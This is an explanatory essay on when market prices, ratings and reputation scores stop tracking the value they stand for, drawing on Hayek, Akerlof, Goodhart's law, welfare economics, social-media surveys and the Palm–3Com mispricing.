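# When market prices, ratings and reputation scores stop tracking value

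## What it means for a price or a score to track value

A proxy is an observable quantity that people use in place of one that is hard to observe. Climate scientists infer past temperatures from the width of tree rings, and economists use income per head as a rough guide to living standards. Markets supply proxies too. A shopper who knows nothing about olive oil may assume the more expensive bottle is better. A traveller picks a hotel by its average guest rating. A buyer on an online marketplace checks what share of a seller's past customers left positive feedback.

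A proxy's target value is the thing it stands for. In these examples, the target values are the quality of the oil, the comfort of the hotel and the honesty of the seller. Other proxies may stand for a worker's ability, a firm's future earnings or people's welfare. The seller's feedback record is a reputation score, which is a summary of past ratings or conduct that people use to predict future conduct.

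A proxy tracks its target if differences in the proxy reliably indicate differences in the target, and continue to do so once people act on the proxy. The second condition matters a great deal for hotel ratings, because owners read them too and can act to raise them. It hardly matters for tree rings, since a tree grows the same way whether or not anyone will later measure it. Reliability is a matter of degree, and how much is needed depends on the use. A rating that separates decent hotels from bad ones may not help a guest choose between a 4.6 and a 4.7.

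### Why people rely on proxies

One reason is that no single person knows enough. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts an economy runs on, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty, are spread among countless people, and that no central office could collect them in time to use them. Prices let people act on these facts without knowing them. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal, and its price rises. Users of tin economise, some switch to substitutes, and the users of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know which of the two events caused the scarcity, and they don't need to, because the price is a "numerical index" that condenses what matters for their decisions and leaves out the rest.

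Hayek conceded that the price mechanism is imperfect and works less well as prices become more rigid. He was much more critical of statistics, because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars. A star rating is such a statistic, since it averages the scores of guests who wanted a quiet room with those of guests who wanted a lively bar. So his case for prices does not automatically apply to ratings.

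Ratings are meant to address a different problem, which is that sellers often know more about quality than buyers do. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed this problem using used cars. An owner has learned whether the car is good, but a buyer cannot tell, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") have to sell at the same price. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price.

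Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars still on offer then withdraw them. At every price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

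Buyers in such a market judge by what Akerlof calls "some market statistic", and a seller who brings a good car to market improves the statistic for everybody but gets almost none of the benefit. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as institutions that counteract this. A brand name informs buyers and lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying it. His account of credit in India shows what happens without such institutions. Large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10 percent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 percent. Only the moneylender knew the villagers personally, so an outsider who tried to profit from the gap would tend to attract the borrowers least likely to repay. Reputation scores are meant to give strangers some of this kind of knowledge.

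### Noise, bias and response

Proxies go wrong in different ways, which need different remedies. The simplest fault is random noise. Suppose an item's score equals its true value plus an independent error, and both value and error follow bell curves centered on zero with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2, and the correlation between score and value is 1 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.71. If someone draws two items at random, the one with the higher score has the higher true value three times out of four.

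An item that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, because value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores and so each accounts for half of the score on average. In general, the expected value is the score times the variance of value, divided by the sum of the variances of value and error.

This is why picking the top scorer disappoints. Among a hundred such items, the highest score will average about 3.5, but the item with that score will have an average value of about 1.8. The best item will have a value of about 2.5, and it is often a different item. Selecting for high scores favors luck as much as quality. The gap between score and value arises even without gaming (effort that raises the score without raising the value), which would widen it.

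Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the same model, a measure equal to the goal plus bell-curve noise, and conclude that no one who selects by an inexact measure can avoid the effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats the effect as the easiest problem of its kind to overcome. Its solution is to "just use Bayes", which here means halving the scores. Both are right, because halving corrects the buyer's expectations but not the buyer's choice. The buyer now expects 1.8 and on average gets 1.8, but the ranking is unchanged, so the buyer takes the same item as before and still misses the best one.

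The correction does change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Averaging ten reviews with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.1. A product that averages 1.5 over ten reviews therefore has a higher expected value (about 1.36) than a product with a single review of 2 (expected value 1).

All this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how badly selection can turn out depends on the shape of the error distribution. When very large errors are common enough, pushing the measure further may do nothing for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or may damage it (the strong form). To illustrate the weak form, suppose a data fault adds 20 points to the scores of one in a thousand items, chosen at random. In a catalogue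 of 10,000 items, the ten or so highest scorers will be the faulty entries, and their average value will be around zero, no better than a random pick.

A stable bias preserves rankings if it affects every item equally. If every guest adds half a star out of politeness, the hotels keep their order. A bias that favours some items over others distorts comparisons between them. If guests at the seaside are in a better mood and give an extra half star, a traveller can still compare two seaside hotels, but a comparison between a seaside hotel and a city hotel is off by half a star. More reviews won't fix this, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. But as long as the bias is stable, anyone who measures it once can correct for it from then on.

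Neither averaging nor a fixed correction works for long if people's responses to the proxy change how it relates to value. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, describe this happening in government accounts. Once ministers promise to protect a category of spending, officials have a reason to file as much as possible under that heading, and the reported figure rises above the true one. Figures from before and after the promise are then no longer comparable, because an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell how much of a later increase is new spending and how much is relabelling.

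According to the same paper, some categories carry such incentives from the start, so the reported figure is inaccurate from then on. This differs from a decline, though people often confuse the two, because a proxy can only stop tracking value if it once tracked it. Customer reviews written in the week of purchase, for example, have never been much help in predicting whether a washing machine will last ten years. The price of a medicine is a faulty measure of need even when the market works well, because it depends on what patients can pay as well as on how badly they need the medicine.

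To show that a proxy has stopped tracking its target, one needs evidence that the two once moved together. This is often hard to get, because people adopted the proxy when they could not observe the target. The evidence helps in choosing a remedy, since removing the reward for a high score may restore a measure that people have distorted but will not fix one that measured something else all along.

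### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The best-known statement about proxies that fail once they are put to use comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart writes in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody leans on it in order to control the economy.

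Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The evidence was thin, and an oil shock and sharp swings in interest rates disturbed the same years. As the noise example suggests, a bank that picks the steadiest-looking of several series is picking partly on luck, and should expect that series to look less steady afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target. Luck could therefore also explain why the chosen measures deteriorated most from their earlier record, but it would not make them less steady than the measures the banks passed over.

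The version that most people quote came later. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, about audits of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, who had written that every measure which becomes a target "becomes a bad measure". Goodhart had said only that a statistical relationship would tend to collapse when an authority tried to exploit it. Strathern's sentence covers any measure of performance and leaves out "tend to". Taken literally, it is too strong. If a hotel owner sets out to raise the hotel's rating and does it by repairing the plumbing, the rating has become a target but is still as good a measure as before.

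Campbell's law, named for the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that it was supposed to keep track of (as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant). The first part resembles Goodhart's law. The second part is that the activity suffers as well as the measure. When teachers drill pupils for a test, the scores become a poorer measure of what the pupils know, and the teaching gets worse too. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his cases, Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote, even though officials guarded the vote elaborately and the census hardly at all. He thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while the census had decided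 very little until recently.

Surrogation, a term from research on management accounting, means mistaking a measure for the thing it measures. For example, a manager whose task is to improve customer satisfaction begins to treat the survey score as if it were satisfaction. This can happen while the score is still accurate, but it makes people less likely to notice if the score stops tracking satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, who coined the term, found that tying pay to a measure made surrogation worse, but that it persisted when they removed the incentive. Paying managers on several measures of the same strategy reduced it.

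"Goodhart's law" has by now become a label for almost any failure of this family, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide the family into four by mechanism:

- In the regressional variant, choosing by an imperfect proxy selects for its error along with the goal, as in the hundred-item example.
- In the extremal variant, choosing very high scores leads into a region where the relation that held among ordinary cases no longer holds.
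- In the causal variant, the person in charge intervenes in a way that itself breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.
- In the adversarial variant, other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

The variants often occur together and do not exactly match what Goodhart or Campbell first wrote. Still, the division shows that the first two, regressional and extremal, can occur without anyone reacting to the measure. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between them to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional error shows up in existing data, whereas extremal failure involves a sharp change outside the range of that data and is harder to foresee. Constant bias is not in the scheme because it does not grow with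 selection.

The harm from the other faults depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard and how widely someone searches for options that score well. In the noise example, a buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two items gets a value about 0.4 below its score on average. If the buyer picks the top scorer out of a hundred, the average shortfall is about 1.8, and it keeps growing as the list gets longer. This is one reason Manheim and Garrabrant consider the problem especially critical for AI.

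## What a price measures when the market works well

Even in a market without noise, mistakes or gaming, a price measures only part of what a good is worth to people. In a competitive market, where no single buyer or seller can move the price, people keep buying a good until one more unit is worth no more to them than it costs. The price therefore equals their marginal willingness to pay, the most they would pay for the last unit they buy. It doesn't show how much they would have paid for earlier units.

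### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith pointed out in 1776 that hardly anything is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has little use but can be exchanged for a great deal. Economists in the 1870s resolved the puzzle by distinguishing the value of one more unit from the value of the whole supply.

Suppose a household would pay $100 for its first cubic meter of water in a month, which it needs for drinking and cooking. It would pay $20 for the second, then $8, $4, $2 and $1 for a sixth. At a price of $2, it buys five and spends $10 on what it would have paid up to $134 for. The $124 difference is its consumer surplus. If someone in the same household buys a diamond ring for $1,000 and would have paid up to $1,100, the surplus on the ring is $100. The ring costs 500 times as much as a cubic meter of water, but the household would lose more by going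 without water.

Changes in spending can mislead in the same way. If a new reservoir halves the price to $1, the household buys a sixth cubic meter and its surplus rises to $129, while its water bill falls from $10 to $6. Spending on online maps and other free digital goods is zero, whatever the goods are worth.

A price is still a good guide to small decisions, such as whether to repair a leaking pipe, but a poor guide to large ones, such as whether a town could manage without a water supply. This leaves most of Hayek's argument intact, because he defended prices as a way of coordinating decisions, not as a measure of welfare. A manufacturer deciding whether to use another ton of tin needs to know what that ton is worth elsewhere, not what all the tin in the world is worth. But if the price leaves out part of the cost, the manufacturer will economize on the wrong things, so some of the gaps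 described below weaken Hayek's argument too.

### The first welfare theorem

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off, by their own preferences, without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every equilibrium of a perfectly competitive market is Pareto efficient. The theorem assumes that everyone takes prices as given and knows what they are buying, so it does not cover Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers cannot judge a car's quality. It also assumes that people always want a little more of something and that there is a market for everything they care about. The theorem still holds when people let software shop for them, provided the software buys what they prefer.

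To prove this, suppose some other allocation made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her income at the market prices, or she would already have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income, or they could have bought it and had money left over for something extra. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than everyone's combined income. But total income equals the value of everything the economy owns and produces, and firms that maximize profit already produce the most valuable output possible at those prices. So the economy cannot supply the new allocation.

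The theorem establishes that nothing is wasted, which is compatible with great misery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* compares two distributions of food among people who care only about how much they eat and never have enough. The first is efficient because no food is wasted, even though millions starve. The second is inefficient because some food is wasted, even though nobody starves.

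A companion result, the second welfare theorem, is that a competitive market can reach any efficient allocation if people start with the right endowments. Many economists take this as a reason to concentrate on efficiency and leave fairness to politics. No real economy has ever met the conditions of either theorem, though, and the ways markets fall short of them are also ways prices diverge from value.

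### Costs and benefits that the price leaves out

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a trade. Suppose a mill sells steel at $500 a ton, the cost of making the last ton, and the smoke from making each ton does $80 of harm to the neighbors. A builder who values a ton at $520 will buy it and gain $20, while the neighbors lose $80.

The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed the standard remedy in 1920, a tax equal to the harm. With an $80 tax the steel costs $580, the builder does without it, and the price again covers the full cost of a ton. But no market supplies the $80 figure, so the tax authority has to work it out. The facts it needs are scattered among the people who breathe the smoke, which is a version of the problem that Hayek raised against central planners.

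Public goods, which people can enjoy without paying and without leaving less for others, may have no useful price. For example, a flood wall might cost $200,000 and protect 1,000 households that would each pay up to $300 for it. The wall is worth $300,000 to them, but each household does best if the others pay, so a company that tried to sell the protection might collect very little. To decide whether to build the wall, a town has to add up what every household would pay, and households have reasons to misstate that amount.

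A seller with market power can keep the price above cost. Suppose a drug costs $20 a dose to make, and the number of doses that patients would buy is 100 minus the price in dollars. Competing firms would sell 80 doses at $20. A monopolist makes the most profit by selling 40 doses at $60. That price still equals what the last buyer would pay, but 40 more patients go without the drug even though they would pay more than a dose costs to make.

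Correcting one of these faults can make matters worse if another remains. Suppose that making each dose also causes $10 of pollution. The best output is then 70 doses, since the seventieth buyer would pay at most $30, the full cost of a dose. A tax of $10 per dose would lead competing firms to that output, but the monopolist, who already makes too little, would cut production from 40 doses to 35. Economists call this problem the theory of the second best, and it is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the significance of the welfare theorems debatable.

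### Unequal incomes

Willingness to pay depends on income as well as on need. Suppose a cleaner who earns $20,000 a year and a banker who earns $1,000,000 both want the last appointment with a specialist. The cleaner bids $50 and the banker bids $200, so the banker gets the appointment.

Comparing what the two stood to gain requires an assumption about how much a dollar matters to each. A common choice is logarithmic utility, which means that every 1 percent rise in income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. An extra dollar then adds 1 divided by the person's income. Each bid is the most that person would pay, so the appointment is worth about 50/20,000 = 0.0025 units of utility to the cleaner and 200/1,000,000 = 0.0002 to the banker, which makes the cleaner's gain 12.5 times as large.

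This result does not depend much on the logarithm. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income raised to some power. The logarithm corresponds to a power of 1, but the cleaner gains more at any power above about 0.35. Among people with equal incomes who value money alike, the higher bid indicates the larger gain. So the bids measure how much each person wants the appointment compared with other things that person could buy, and they mislead only when someone compares them across incomes.

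Cost-benefit analysis, which governments often use to compare policies, adds up bids like these and so gives more weight to the preferences of the rich. Distributional weights are the usual correction. An analyst who assumes logarithmic utility and a reference income of $50,000 multiplies each bid by 50,000 and divides the result by the bidder's income. The cleaner's bid then counts as $125 and the banker's as $10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analysts commonly skip this adjustment because it is a bother.

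In 2023, revised US federal guidelines allowed agencies to use weights and suggested a power of 1.4, at which the cleaner's gain would be about 60 times the banker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* counts the revision among recent efforts to bring official practice closer to economic theory. President Trump ordered the withdrawal of the guidelines' main document in January 2025.

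Many economists object to weights because they doubt that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. They also argue that governments should choose the policies with the largest total gain and redistribute through taxes. The banker could pay the cleaner $100 for the appointment and leave both of them better off than if the cleaner had kept it. The argument is good when somebody actually pays the compensation. In cost-benefit analysis the compensation is hypothetical, and in the auction the banker's money goes to the clinic.

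### When choices are evidence of welfare

Even among people with equal incomes, what someone would pay for a thing is evidence of how much it adds to their welfare only if people tend to want what is good for them. Some economists and philosophers avoid this problem by defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. But people sometimes want things because of false beliefs, and some knowingly sacrifice their own good for a cause. The definition also implies that a government could make people better off by persuading them to want what they already have.

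Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, proposed a weaker link, on which preferences are evidence of welfare and do not constitute it. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions that Daniel Hausman's later version of the view places on choosers:

- They have true beliefs about the alternatives open to them.
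- They are competent judges of what is good for them.
- They aim at their own well-being.

Someone who meets all three conditions will refuse a drink laced with arsenic. A smoker who knows the risks and would be better off quitting, but lacks the willpower, does not meet all three. A hungry person who gives a sandwich to somebody hungrier doesn't either, though in that case nothing has gone wrong.

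To tell whether the conditions hold, an economist needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes like "enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse" are enough. Hersch objects that the same platitudes also support other measures, including life satisfaction surveys and life expectancy. When the measures disagree about a policy, Hausman's account gives no reason to prefer the one based on people's choices.

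*Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid users to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The users became happier, less anxious and less depressed. Yet the median payment they wanted for another month without it was $86, only a little below the $100 they had asked for at the start. Sunstein suggests that they may have stuck close to the figure they had already named, or that they may care about things mood surveys miss, such as keeping up with politics, which they did less well while off Facebook.

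Sunstein's survey found that the value people put on Facebook depends heavily on how the question is worded. The median user would pay $5 a month to use the site but would want $99 a month to give it up. Sunstein suspects that many people gave low answers to protest paying for something that has always been free.

One response is to correct choices for error before using them as evidence. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize this approach for assuming that people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. If they don't, the analyst who removes the mistakes has to decide what the person wants. That seems a serious problem for valuing Facebook, where nobody can say whether $5 or $99 is the mistake.

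### Products that their users would pay to remove

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) examined whether people may sensibly choose a product and still wish it did not exist. In 2023 they asked American college students about TikTok and Instagram, and a separate group about navigation apps such as Google Maps for comparison. The students went through three steps.

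1. They stated how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on.
2. They answered the same question on the assumption that the researchers had also asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate, for pay.
3. They chose whether all participating students, themselves included, should deactivate. They could ask for money to agree to this or give up money to bring it about. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss, so that choosers would not have to worry about harming them.

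To encourage honest answers, a computer drew the payment at random, and only students who had asked for less than that amount could receive it. Asking for too much could not raise the payment, but it could keep a student from getting it.

| Average answer among users | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| To deactivate alone | asked for $55 | asked for $47 | asked for $49 |
| To deactivate when others are asked to as well | asked for $39 | asked for $37 | asked for $41 |
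| For all participating students to deactivate | offered $24 | offered $6 | asked for $17 |
| Share who preferred that all deactivate, with no payment | 60% | 46% | 26% |

The ordinary measure of consumer surplus, $55, compares using TikTok with being off it while everyone else is on it. By that measure, TikTok does its users a lot of good. Compared with a campus where the other participants have left too, the average user was $24 worse off. Taken at face value, the $79 difference is what it costs a student to be the one left out. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid even more than users to have the others leave, $65 on average.

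Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram and TikTok users who wished the platforms didn't exist why they kept using them. Of these users, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok group described something like addiction.

The result is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. Individual answers varied so much that the average offer of $6 is within one standard error of zero. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' figures, the median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to agree to a joint deactivation.

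The maps group's average also fell, by $32, although few people feel left out for lack of a navigation app. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may dislike large technology companies or other people's phone use. If the whole fall came from the way the researchers asked the question, adding $32 back would give an average gain of about $8 for TikTok and about $26 for Instagram. The evidence that the ordinary measure overstates the benefit of social media is therefore stronger than the evidence that the benefit is negative.

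There are other reasons for caution. Only about half of the users the researchers approached agreed to take part. The joint deactivation never happened, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up. When the researchers simply asked TikTok users whether they would rather live in a world without TikTok, only 33 percent said yes. By comparison, 60 percent preferred a four-week break for everyone. Among Instagram users asked the same question about Instagram, 57 percent said yes.

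Many of these students seem to meet all of Hausman's conditions. They know the apps well, they are thinking of themselves, and most do not describe themselves as addicted. Their choices are good evidence about the alternatives they actually face. But no individual can choose a campus without TikTok, so market behavior is no evidence of how much students would like one. The ordinary measure was misleading because it relied on choices that left out this option. The researchers offered students that option and measured their willingness to pay for it.

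This is an externality on people who stay away, which is a reason for a corrective tax. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, see their findings as support for taxing social media use, and especially for regulating features that make it unpleasant not to have an account. A company can use such features to raise demand without improving its product. A measure aimed at a single platform may achieve less than the calculations suggest. In a later experiment, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people value other social apps much more when everyone leaves TikTok at once than when one user leaves alone, so many of them might end up in the same position on another app.

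### Goods that people refuse to price

Some philosophers think that money is the wrong measure of value for certain goods, however carefully the sum is worked out. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways. They may love a friend, respect a colleague or admire a painting, but a price reflects only how much someone wants a thing for their own use. Michael Sandel argues in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that payment can also spoil a good. For example, an apology is worth less to the person who receives it if somebody paid a company to write it.

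Economists usually answer that willingness to pay measures what people would give up for something, not why they value it. They add that the trade-off remains even when people refuse to name a price. A highway department that spends $5 million on a barrier expected to save one life, but rejects a $20 million barrier expected to do the same, has put a value on saving a life whether or not it says so. If the figure is explicit, people can at least check whether the department applies it to every road.

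This is a convincing answer to Anderson where a budget is limited and somebody has to decide. It does not answer Sandel, because it assumes that the good stays the same when money enters. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in Israel in a study published in 2000. Six of ten day-care centers introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, whereas a higher price should reduce demand for an ordinary good. Parents apparently now saw the teachers' extra time as something they could buy and no longer felt guilty about taking it. They kept coming late after the centers dropped the fine.

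## Market prices that drift from fundamental value

The price of a share is a proxy for its fundamental value, the present value of the payments its owner can expect to receive. Later payments count for less, because money invested today would earn a return in the meantime. Suppose a share will pay a dividend of $5 next year, investors expect the dividend to grow by 2 percent a year, and they require a return of 7 percent on shares this risky. The fundamental value is then 5/(0.07 − 0.02) = $100. If they expected growth of 4 percent, it would be $167. Nobody knows how a company's dividends will grow over the coming decades, so nobody can check the price against the fundamental value directly.

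In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), Lamont and Thaler distinguish two claims that are both called market efficiency. One is that investors cannot easily earn more than a normal return for the risk they take. The other is that prices are right, meaning they equal fundamental value. If prices are right, there are no easy profits, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, if nobody can bet against a share, it could sell for ten times its value without giving anyone a way to profit from the error.

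Professional fund managers rarely beat the market. This is mainly evidence that investors can't reliably earn excess profits, though people often take it as evidence that prices are right. The accuracy of prices matters to more people than shareholders, because a company with an inflated share price can cheaply raise money that would have done more good elsewhere.

### Why prices cannot contain all available information

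A price can only reflect information that somebody has gathered. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this leads to a paradox. Suppose traders can pay for research that reveals part of what a share will pay out. Those who do the research buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so other traders treat a high price as good news. If nothing else moved the price, they could infer the result of the research from it. Each researcher could then save the cost of research and learn the same thing from the price. But if they all did that, the price would contain no information and research would become profitable again, so neither situation can last.

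The paradox disappears if something besides information moves the price. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the number of shares for sale varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or just a shortage of shares. More traders take up research until those who pay for it end up no better off than those who only watch the price. They call the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

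They solve a version in which payoffs follow bell curves. In it, the variance of the payoff for someone who sees only the price is e^(2ac) times the variance for someone who has done the research, where c is the cost of the research and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If research would cut the variance from 2 to 1 and e^(2ac) is 1.2, the price alone cuts it to 1.2, so anyone can get 80 percent of the reduction without paying for research. The price becomes less informative when research becomes more expensive. Greater randomness in supply doesn't change how informative the price is, because it draws in just enough extra researchers to offset it.

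Fama (1991), the economist most closely associated with market efficiency, calls the extreme version of the efficient market hypothesis "surely false" in his review *Efficient Capital Markets*. He prefers a weaker version, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the gains from acting on more of it would not cover the cost. Prices would then still be good proxies for value wherever research is cheap. Larger errors require both traders who are mistaken about value and an obstacle that keeps better-informed traders from correcting the price.

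### Noise traders and the limits of arbitrage

*Noise* (Black, 1986) uses the term "noise trading" for trading on noise as if it were information. Black thought markets needed it. Someone who has studied a company and wants to sell must ask why anybody else wants to buy. If the buyer has studied it just as carefully, one of the two is making a mistake, and both have reason to hold back. Noise traders trade anyway, which gives informed traders someone to trade with and a reason to do research. But they also push prices away from value. More noise trading attracts more informed traders, but Black still expected it to make prices less accurate, because informed traders limit how much they risk.

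Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that such traders could not distort prices for long. To push prices away from value, they would have to buy high and sell low on average, so they would lose money to better-informed traders and eventually leave the market. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which this argument fails.

In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend, r, forever. Anyone can convert the safe asset into one unit of goods and back, so its price is always 1. The other asset is in fixed supply. Its fundamental value is also 1, but its price depends on what people will pay. Investors buy when young and sell when old, so they care about the price one period ahead. Some are noise traders, who misjudge that price by an amount that varies at random. The price of the second asset works out as

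price = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

Here μ is the share of noise traders, ρ is how much they currently overestimate next period's price, ρ\* and σ² are the mean and variance of ρ, and γ measures risk aversion. The second term on the right is the effect of today's mood, and the third is the effect of lasting optimism or pessimism. The last term is a discount all investors demand because the next generation of noise traders may be more pessimistic.

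Suppose half of the investors are noise traders who are right on average (ρ\* = 0), their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the dividend is 0.05 and γ = 1. The asset then sells for about 0.91 on average, and its price typically differs from that average by about 0.05, although nobody doubts the dividend. A rational investor who buys at 0.91 may have to sell at 0.86. That risk keeps rational investors from buying enough to bring the price back to 1.

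Noise traders may not disappear from the market either. If they are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset and can earn more than rational investors, because they bear more of the risk they create. The result requires many people to make the same mistake at once, since rational investors could diversify away the risk from many small, unrelated errors. It also requires short horizons, because someone who could hold the asset forever could buy it at a discount, collect the full dividend and ignore later prices.

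*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives a reason why professional investors have short horizons. In practice, arbitrage usually requires capital and involves risk, unlike the textbook case of buying an asset in one place and selling the same asset for more in another. A small number of specialists do most arbitrage, with other people's money.

Arbitrage can fail just when prices are furthest from value. For example, a fund with $100 million from clients might borrow another $100 million and buy an asset for $80 a unit that its managers rightly believe is worth $100. If the price falls to $60, the fund's holding is worth $150 million, which leaves only $50 million for the clients after the debt. The opportunity has improved, since a return to $100 would now bring a gain of 67 percent rather than 25. But the clients cannot judge the trade themselves, and they see that the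 managers have lost half their money. If they withdraw the rest, or the lender wants to be repaid, the fund has to sell at $60, which pushes the price down further.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bet that the prices of similar assets would converge, but in 1998 they moved further apart after Russia defaulted on its debt. The fund ran out of cash and had to close its positions at large losses, although many of those positions might have made money if it could have held them longer.

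### Palm and 3Com

Most examples of mispricing are open to dispute because they depend on an estimate of value. In a few cases, though, the same asset has had two prices. On 2 March 2000, the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary, to the public. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders by the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

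Palm closed at $95.06 that day, so the 1.525 Palm shares due to the owner of each 3Com share were worth $144.97. But a 3Com share closed at $81.81, which implies a value of minus $63.16 a share for everything else 3Com owned (its "stub"), or minus $22 billion in total. The rest of 3Com was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Its shareholders could not lose more than they had paid, so a negative value made no sense. Newspapers explained the discrepancy the next day, yet the stub stayed negative for 47 trading days.

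Lamont and Thaler looked for every case between 1996 and 2000 in which a parent company sold less than 20 percent of a subsidiary and announced it would give the rest to its shareholders. They found 18. Nine stubs were clearly positive, three were marginal and six were clearly negative. All six negative cases involved technology companies, and in five of them the stub was negative for at least two months.

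They argue that some investors overpaid for Palm out of ignorance or enthusiasm, and that others could not correct the price because Palm was hard to sell short. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back at a lower price before returning it. The brokers and institutions that controlled much of Palm's stock had generally agreed not to lend it right after the initial public offering. Private investors, whose shares rarely reach the lending market, held many of the other shares.

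The gap closed as more shares became available to borrow. By mid-March, short sellers had borrowed and sold 19 percent of the Palm shares in public hands. By mid-July the figure was 148 percent, which is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. Lamont and Thaler conclude that the price was wrong even though no one was passing up an easy profit.

*A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024) argues that Palm's share price may have been right. Owners of publicly traded Palm shares could lend them to short sellers, who paid fees of up to 60 percent a year, but 3Com could not lend the shares it still held. The traded shares should therefore have had a higher price than the shares 3Com held.

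In their example, a Palm share costs $100 and the spin-off is a year away. A lender earns 34 percent a year in fees, 6 points of which match the ordinary interest rate. About $28 of the price reflects lending income, and a Palm share inside 3Com is worth $72. If Palm rises by $1, a 3Com share should rise by about 1.5 × 0.72 = $1.08, not $1.50. If the spin-off were six months away, the lending income would be worth about $14.

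The theory fits what happened in May. After trading closed on 8 May, 3Com announced that the spin-off would take place on 27 July, months earlier than expected. The next day Palm fell by almost 10 percent and 3Com rose by more than 10 percent. Cherkes and colleagues expected both moves, because Palm's owners would collect fees for a shorter time and 3Com's owners no longer had to worry about a cancellation. 3Com's shares moved by an average of $0.90 for each $1 move in Palm's before the announcement, and by $1.30 afterwards. But if Palm was overpriced, it should also have fallen on news that made betting against it safer, so the May evidence does not rule out Lamont and Thaler's account.

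Lending fees explain the first day's prices less well. The fee records that Cherkes and colleagues obtained begin on 10 April. Even if the highest fee, 60 percent a year, had applied from the first day until 3Com's planned deadline of 1 December, it would have accounted for only about 36 percent of Palm's price. The stub would still have been about minus $11 a share.

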